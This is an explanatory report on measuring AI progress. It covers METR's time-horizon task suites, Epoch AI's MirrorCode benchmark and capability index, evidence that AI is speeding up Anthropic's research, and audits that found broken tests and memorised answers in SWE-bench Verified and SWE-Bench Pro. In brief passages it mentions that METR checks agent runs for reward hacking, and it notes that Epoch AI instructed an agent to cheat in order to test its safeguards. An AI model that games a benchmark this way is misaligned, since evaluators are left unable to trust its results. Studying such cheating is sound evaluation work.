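The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold to re-test. It re-tested only 14 of the 33 models in TH1, leaving out some that were no longer available and others that had been well behind the best models when they were released.

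### Why new tasks can change the trend

TH1.1 lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%.

The estimated time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, so Opus 4.5's horizon is now 91 times as long as GPT-4's, up from 54 times. That is 6.5 doublings instead of 5.7. The models came out 986 days apart, so the doubling time between them falls from 172 days to 151, although neither model has changed.

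GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take people a few minutes, and Opus 4.5's on tasks that take several hours. GPT-4's horizon therefore falls if the revised suite's short tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, and Opus 4.5's rises if the long tasks are easier. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It accepts that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity but considers the suite better overall.

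METR also checked whether a change in software had affected the results. Along with the tasks, it had replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria. But when it ran three models on the new tasks, the choice of system made almost no difference; o3's horizon, for example, was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. The new tasks, along with random variation between runs, therefore explain most of the change.

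The new doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 is just inside TH1's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so their results should differ by less than the interval allows.

### The 16-hour limit

TH1.1 was almost saturated within weeks. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The ends of that interval are four doublings apart, or about 17 months of progress at the TH1.1 rate for models since 2023. METR also found that the results became more sensitive to choices in the analysis as the suite neared saturation. Correcting the curve-fitting error in March lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

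The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because Opus 4.6 failed few of the long tasks. To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of task families, tasks and runs from the data, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits a new curve each time. Some samples leave out most of the model's failures, and in those the curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. A very low horizon is less likely because the model passed many tasks of a few hours, and most samples include plenty of those successes.

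Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated and called for even longer tasks.

The next record came from an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. On 8 May, 14 weeks after releasing TH1.1, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

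Five tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model passes about half of all tasks of a given length, its score on five random ones has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Repeating each task helps little, since models tend to get the same result each time.

The saturated suite also made forecasts hard to check. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it exceeding 40. By early March, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Part of her evidence came from projects outside the suite that would each take a person weeks or months. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a very large game. The results were imperfect, but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons.

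### The November 2026 suite

METR published results from its second extension, TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses TH2 to assess how far public models could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Others are more open-ended, and a few of these test judgement and have no automatic grader.

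Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025.

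The new doubling time of about 110 days is close to what the previous suite showed. It falls between TH1.1's 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon length also fits reasonably well. If the best horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached a 40-hour week around August.

A 40-hour horizon is also at the top of the range that Cotra thought likely in January. If the trend continues, the best models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, around mid-2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for that milestone was mid-2029.

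### Mostly estimated human times

As Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the "working week" in the main result is largely a judgement about how long people would need for the tasks.

Random errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans tend to inflate the strongest models' time horizons, as they probably did in the previous suite. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in that suite's human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Both effects are probably larger in a suite where most times are estimates.

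The doubling time would also be wrong if METR's times were right for short tasks but not for long ones. Suppose the best horizon appears to grow from 4 hours to 40 in a year, which is a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the 40-hour tasks really take 20 hours, the horizon grew fivefold instead of tenfold, and the doubling time was 5.2 months. If they really take 80 hours, the doubling time was about 2.8 months.

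The earlier suite gives some independent support for fast growth, since it had a larger share of measured times. But most of its longest tasks also had only estimated times, so its results for the strongest models have the same weakness.

Even accurate times might not be a good guide to how hard the new tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, and there could be another among tasks that take weeks, which their data did not cover. They recommend publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons, especially when longer tasks are added to a suite. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics in their report.

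### The cost of timing people for weeks

METR could replace the estimates with measured times by paying people to do the tasks, but the cost rises quickly with task length. Only about half of people's attempts at the original HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so METR needed about two attempts to get each usable time. At that rate, getting three usable times for a 40-hour task would take almost six attempts and about 234 hours of work.

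Thirty such tasks would take about 7,000 hours, nearly three times the total for the original suite. Thirty month-long tasks would take about 29,000 hours, or $2.9 million at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. These figures are rough. People who fail may stop early, which would lower the cost, but they may also fail more often on longer tasks.

Timing people is also slow, because each attempt at a month-long task takes at least a month. If the best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 21% in that month, so the suite would be closer to saturation by the time METR finished timing people.

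Testing the models is quicker but still slow. METR has to check for reward hacking and confirm that the model had a large enough budget, and software failures often force restarts. According to METR's description of the earlier suite, about 1,000 runs should in theory take a day, but a full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Tasks that take an agent days would make evaluations even longer.

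### MirrorCode and copying existing programs

A benchmark can include very long tasks without timing anyone if a program can check whether the work is correct. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, does this in *MirrorCode* by having agents rebuild existing software. METR helped develop the benchmark and paid for part of the work. Rein (2026) presented the preliminary *MirrorCode* results in April as evidence that AI could already do some weeks-long coding tasks.

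MirrorCode uses 25 command-line programs, including Unix utilities, programming language interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent has to write its own version of a program, usually in a specified language that may differ from the original's. It receives the program's documentation and some example test inputs. It can run the original any number of times and see the output, but it can't read the source code or use the internet.

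Epoch AI grades the copy by running it on hundreds or thousands of test cases and comparing its output with the original's, character by character. The agent can check its work against some of the tests at any time. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the answers to the tests it has seen. A task counts as solved only if the copy passes every test.

The original program is the biggest opportunity for cheating, because an agent could submit code that runs it and passes on the output. Epoch AI prevents this by copying the agent's code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. To test the safeguards, Epoch AI also told an agent to cheat, and no attempt succeeded with the current scaffold.

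One of the programs, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. The best copies passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, which covered a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, but it doesn't count as solved under the benchmark's strict rule.

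The estimate of 2 to 17 weeks suggests how hard it is to judge the length of such a project. The upper figure is 8.5 times the lower one, or 3.1 doublings, which is about 11 months of AI progress at METR's latest doubling time. This uncertainty does not affect MirrorCode's scores, which depend only on whether the copy works. But calculating a time horizon from the same results would require a single estimate of the human time for gotree.

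According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Opus 5.5.

The current leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and uses 15 medium and large ones, each rebuilt in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. A model makes three attempts at each of the 30 resulting tasks, with a limit of seven days and 10 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. In the original study, a single run of one large task took 19 days and cost $2,600. Under the new rules, it would have ended after a week. Because the programs and budgets have changed, leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those in the original paper.

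Contamination is harder to prevent in MirrorCode than in METR's mostly private suite. MirrorCode's programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of it and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the successes, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private.

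MirrorCode's method also limits the kind of work it can measure. The agent can check the original program at any time to answer any question about what the new one should do. Developers of new software rarely have such a reference, and they can spend much of their time deciding what to build.

### One long task or many short ones

A project that takes a person a month may consist of many smaller jobs. METR excludes tasks that people could easily do in parallel, which removes the clearest cases. But most long software projects can be divided to some extent, and how easily a project can be divided affects how hard it is for an AI.

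Suppose a 160-hour project has four parts of 40 hours each, and a model has a 50% chance of getting each part right. If it can't check its work and gets one try at each part, it completes the whole project about 6% of the time. If it can test each part and make up to three independent attempts, it completes each part 87.5% of the time and all four 59% of the time. A model with a one-week horizon would then appear to have a horizon of about a month. Real attempts are not fully independent, so retrying would help less, but projects that allow testing and retries would still be much easier than those that don't.

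MirrorCode resembles the second case. An agent rebuilding gotree can work on one command at a time and compare each with the original program before moving on. Epoch AI notes that the agent must still design a structure for the whole program, since it can't see the original code and so can't translate it piece by piece. Still, frequent, reliable feedback may explain why a model could almost finish a project of 2 to 17 weeks several months before METR put the best models' horizon at about one week.

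METR's self-contained tasks also leave out working with other people, which month-long projects usually involve. A suite of month-long tasks for a single agent would therefore be unusual, because someone would have to specify all the work in advance and the agent would never have to coordinate with anyone.

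## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

A capability index puts old and new benchmarks on one scale by using models that were tested on more than one of them. Those models' scores show how much harder one benchmark is than another. Unlike METR's time horizon, the index doesn't require measuring how long people take to complete the tasks.

Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks this way into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

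### How shared results join two benchmarks

The index uses the S-shaped curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task:

expected score = sigmoid(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope.

Take an old benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a new one with a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1. Two models would get these scores:

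| Model's ability | Old benchmark (D = 0) | New benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

The old benchmark is nearly saturated and separates the models by 4 percentage points. The new one separates them by 38.

In practice, evaluators know only the scores, so they estimate capability and difficulty by inverting the sigmoid: ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(C − D), where p is the score. The weaker model's 95% on the old benchmark puts it about 3 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 50% on the new benchmark means its capability equals the new benchmark's difficulty. The new benchmark is therefore about 3 units harder. If the stronger model takes only the new benchmark, its 88% puts it about 2 units above that benchmark and so about 5 units above the old one, which it never took. Evaluators can therefore retire the old benchmark and still compare new models with earlier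 ones.

This example assumes that the slopes are known. Estimating them requires scores from at least two models on both benchmarks. If the difference between the two models' values of ln(p/(1 − p)) is twice as large on the first benchmark as on the second, the first benchmark's slope is twice as large.

A link between benchmarks is weak if it depends on models that score near the top or bottom of either one. With a slope of 1, an increase in score from 50% to 51% raises a model's estimated ability by 0.04 units, but an increase from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.7. A few broken tasks could cause an error that large. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

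Shared results determine the distances between models and benchmarks, but not the zero point or the size of the unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the zero point and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other model's margin of error measures the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

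Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best reproduced the known scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained 81% of the variation in scores on average.

The slopes also indicate how long a benchmark is likely to last. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a shallower slope. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that takes them about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. The steeper benchmark separates models of similar ability better while it lasts.

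### The speed-up of 2024

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first came out in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's latest public trend, based on data from 1 September 2026. The best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year.

The size of the speed-up depends on where the analysis starts and how it divides the models. Using data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found growth of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. That is a ratio of 1.85, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The date of the change was also uncertain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

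A bend in such a line can easily be noise. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test, fitting eight types of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models best predicted the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

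On WeirdML, however, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their training on these conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically graded work. The evidence for faster progress is much weaker for work that is hard to grade.

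### Has Anthropic sped up again?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence for a further speed-up. It uses the AECI, a capability index that Anthropic built by adapting Epoch AI's method and adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

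METR judged more broadly that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already includes most of the 2024 speed-up.

METR had unusually good access for this assessment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions, listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore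 examine the argument based on the index, but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

Some of the apparent speed-up shows only when unreleased models are included. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate.

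Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table shows how many points per year the best available score gained from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The dividing point is the best model available in early October 2025, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic and GPT-5 Pro for the whole industry.

| Best model from | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 | Ratio |
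|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Any company | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's public models began improving faster, but progress across the industry sped up much less. Anthropic had the leading model at the start, was 3.4 points behind OpenAI in October 2025, and was back in the lead by June 2026. If its models had kept improving at their earlier rate, they would have gained about 9 points after October instead of 15.6. Closing the gap with OpenAI accounts for about half of the extra gain.

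These ratios are imprecise and depend on the end date. If Fable 5's true score were 3 points lower, which is within its margin of error, Anthropic's ratio would be 1.4. Epoch AI's data contain no better model up to mid-August, and extending the second period until then lowers the ratios to 1.4 for Anthropic and 1.0 for the industry.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also mentions catching up as a possible explanation for Mythos's strong results. Another is an unusually large increase in the amount of computation used to train it. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. A company can't keep making such jumps at the same rate. If scores normally rise by 14 points a year and one large training run adds another 7, progress looks 1.5 times as fast over that year but only 1.25 times as fast over two years.

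METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. The index can't show whether METR is right, because it measures how good the models are, not how Anthropic improved them.

The cause matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. In August, the company published a document saying that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*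 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Other companies keep their own indices. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes an "OpenAI ECI", lines of code changed and the number of experiments among its measures of research output.

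The reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be right. Each index follows one company's models on benchmarks that the company chose, and one company can speed up while another does not. Raw scores on Anthropic's index also cannot be compared with those on Epoch AI's, because few results connect Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones.

### What can bend the curve

A claim such as "1.9 times as fast" doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary units, because moving the zero point or changing the size of the unit leaves the ratio between two growth rates the same. It does depend on the points being evenly spaced. That spacing comes from the formula, in which each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same amount. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, ten points multiply the odds by about 8, which takes a model from 1% to 8%, or from 50% to 89%.

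Those two gains can have very different practical value. A company that wants to delegate routine work would care little about a rise from 1% to 8%. Someone looking for a mathematical proof that a computer can check might care a great deal, because one success in many attempts is enough. Epoch AI similarly warns in its guide to the index that a linear scale does not make other outcomes linear. Even the highest scores don't guarantee usable work. According to *Our latest work*, the two models at the top of the ECI in November 2026 fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

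Saturation can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose broken tasks cap a benchmark's scores at 90%, but the formula assumes 100% is possible. With a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3, models with true abilities of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 would appear to have abilities of 2.8, 3.7, 4.3, 4.8 and 5.0. Each model is one unit better than the last, but the apparent gain shrinks from 0.9 units to 0.2. If evaluators then added a harder benchmark without this fault, progress would seem to speed up again.

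Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. Until more results come in, the method could overrate a model that makes progress on one of them.

Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds data, so even old scores change. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.0 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the December 2025 data but 0.3 points behind in the September 2026 data. Both gaps are well within the margins of error, but 2 points is about seven weeks of progress at the current rate.

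The choice of benchmarks also determines which skills count. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore raise Claude's score relative to Gemini's, even if neither model changed. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would have about the same effect as counting it twice.

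A company's own index may be especially vulnerable to this. If the company writes most of its new benchmarks to test skills it is training its models on, the index will rise faster than the models' ability at other work. Epoch AI faces a related bias because developers choose which scores to publish, and it runs its own evaluations to reduce this bias. It also suspects that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise more heavily for benchmarks, which would make those models look closer to the best proprietary ones than they are.

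### Converting an index score into a time horizon

An index score would be easier to interpret if it corresponded to a length of task. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their ability estimates to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which gave

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65 on the original scale, which the formula converts to a time horizon of about three hours. METR's estimate at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes.

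The researchers fitted the line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average would have.

A fit of 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any two measures that improve with each generation of models will be closely related. The test also used models from the same period as those used to fit the line, so it provides little evidence about whether the relationship will hold for much stronger models.

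Forecasts based on the formula are reliable only if it holds far beyond that range. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and gave a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks for the horizon. Applying the formula to the upper and lower limits of their growth rate gives the same two figures, if a week means 168 hours. The interval therefore seems to allow for uncertainty about growth but not about the conversion. In 40-hour working weeks, the interval runs from about 11 weeks to about two and a half years.

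When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it gave a simpler rule that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months, somewhat slower than METR's latest estimate of about 3.6 months.

The rule is less reliable for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have ECI scores of about 150, but their horizons on METR's January 2026 suite were about 3.5 and 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points more than Opus 4.5, so by the rule its horizon should have been about 10.7 hours. METR's first estimate was 14.5 hours, although the confidence interval included 10.7.

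Claude's strength in coding may explain some of the mismatch, since the ECI covers much more than software work. Epoch AI calculates a separate index for software engineering, which might convert to time horizons more accurately.

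## Broken tasks and leaked answers in SWE-bench and its successors

Pass rates and capability indices are reliable only if an agent passes a task when it has done the work and fails when it hasn't. This has been hard to achieve with SWE-bench and its two main successors, each meant to fix the faults of the benchmark before it. OpenAI helped make the first successor, SWE-bench Verified, and recommended the second, SWE-Bench Pro. In 2026, OpenAI audited both and withdrew its support for them.

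| Benchmark | Tasks | Main change | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Repairs to real software | 1.96% (2023) | 20% (2024) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Developers removed unfair tasks | 33.2% (2024) | 95.5% (2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 731 | Larger changes and fuller instructions | 23.3% (2025) | 80.3% (2026) |

The two 2026 scores are for Claude Mythos 5. R&D World (2026) took them from Anthropic's documentation, and they come from the company's own runs. The best run in Bulut's data from the public Verified leaderboard solved 79.2% of the tasks.

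### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The tasks that passed the strict 2024 screening were mostly short. According to OpenAI, 196 of the 500 would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

By February 2026, the best published score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

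The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests accept only one way to implement the solution. For example, one task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it reads type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers happened to write as part of their fix. The instructions don't mention this function, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests check what it does.

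In another 26 tasks, the tests cover work that the instructions leave out. For example, one task is based on a change to sympy, a mathematics library, that fixed three problems. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining seven tasks have other faults.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark. Even 16.4% is more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks can be passed, but they may also accept incomplete solutions.

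If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6%. Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, so it failed about 22 tasks and passed at least 59 of the faulty ones. Some of the faults may have been less serious than the reviewers thought. The model may also have supplied details missing from the instructions by following the conventions of the surrounding code or remembering the developers' fix.

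### How answers leak and how OpenAI tested for it

The answers to SWE-bench tasks can end up in a model's training data in several ways. The developers' fix becomes part of the project's code, the discussion stays on GitHub, and release notes may describe the change. AI companies train on large amounts of this material. The benchmark itself is also available to download.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One concerned Django, a framework for building websites, and its hidden tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions don't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2.

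To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 received the task's instructions, reference solution and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details of the task from the other model. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the other model had revealed. When a case looked like strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away.

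All three models had memorized some of the tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the instructions and the exact fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the right file and function in another task and quoted a developer's comment word for word. After a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that a fix had added.

These examples show that the models had seen some answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered. A model might also recall a fix under repeated questioning but not use it in an ordinary attempt. The 31 near-impossible tasks are better evidence that memory helps, although GPT-5.2 could have guessed some of the missing details.

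Older research suggests the effect can be large. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. The study found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like their training data and on those least like it. But common kinds of problems may also be easier, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

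After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Decoder suggests a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open models, look better. But OpenAI's evidence also pointed to contamination in its own models, and anyone can check the faulty tests it described.

### What SWE-Bench Pro changed

The data and evaluation company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into three sets. The public set contains 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. The held-out set contains 858 private tasks from 12 other open-source projects. The commercial set contains 276 tasks from 18 codebases owned by startups. Scale publishes scores on the commercial set but not its tasks.

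Deng and colleagues tried to reduce contamination by choosing open-source projects with "copyleft" licences, such as the GPL. These generally require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it on the same terms, which might discourage AI companies from training on the code, although it is still public. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro in February 2026, it found contamination that was rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. By April, OpenAI had added a note about memorisation to GPT-5.5's score on Pro. Ganhotra found a similar footnote in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7.

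Pro's tasks are also larger. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. Pro excludes tasks with the smallest changes, and its average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

Verified's creators discarded tasks with vague instructions, while Pro's creators added the missing information by rewriting the descriptions and listing requirements based on what the hidden tests check. In one task, the agent has to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements specify the name of a new function, the web address the software should use, and what should happen if Google Books returns more than one match. Where necessary, a separate section names the functions and classes that the tests will call.

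Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. The extra details may also make the work easier by telling the agent how to design its solution.

OpenAI says that the best models' score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but part of this increase came from larger budgets. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% on the main leaderboard, which allows 250 steps and has no cost limit, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5 could therefore gain about a third of the 57 points just from more effort and a larger budget. The best score on Scale's leaderboard, which doesn't include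 Mythos 5, is 61.5%.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Criticism of Pro appeared the day after OpenAI recommended it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, analysed with Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely check the requested feature. One task asks the agent to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests provide an email address. In another, the developers wrote tests that matched their own mistake. The tests require an operator meaning "is not one of" to return "false" for a number that isn't in the list, so a correct solution fails.

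OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a larger audit of the public set. OpenAI published it on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

In one review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task with access to the project's code. They could run tests and read nearby files, which helped them judge whether a missing detail was reasonably easy to work out. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the public set.

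In the other review, five software engineers assessed each task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis, and they sent disagreements for further review. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. From the two results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro is broken.

The faults were mainly of four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** reject correct solutions that differ from the developers' own.
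- **Underspecified instructions** leave out something that the tests check and that the agent can't reasonably infer.
- **Misleading instructions** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library in which the instructions call for one space but the test expects two.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.

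The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. This was the fault the engineers chose most often in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both figures may be too low, because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that is too lenient may produce few failures. This could explain why leniency was the most common fault in the LessWrong audit, which used a random sample, but accounted for a minority of the faults in OpenAI's.

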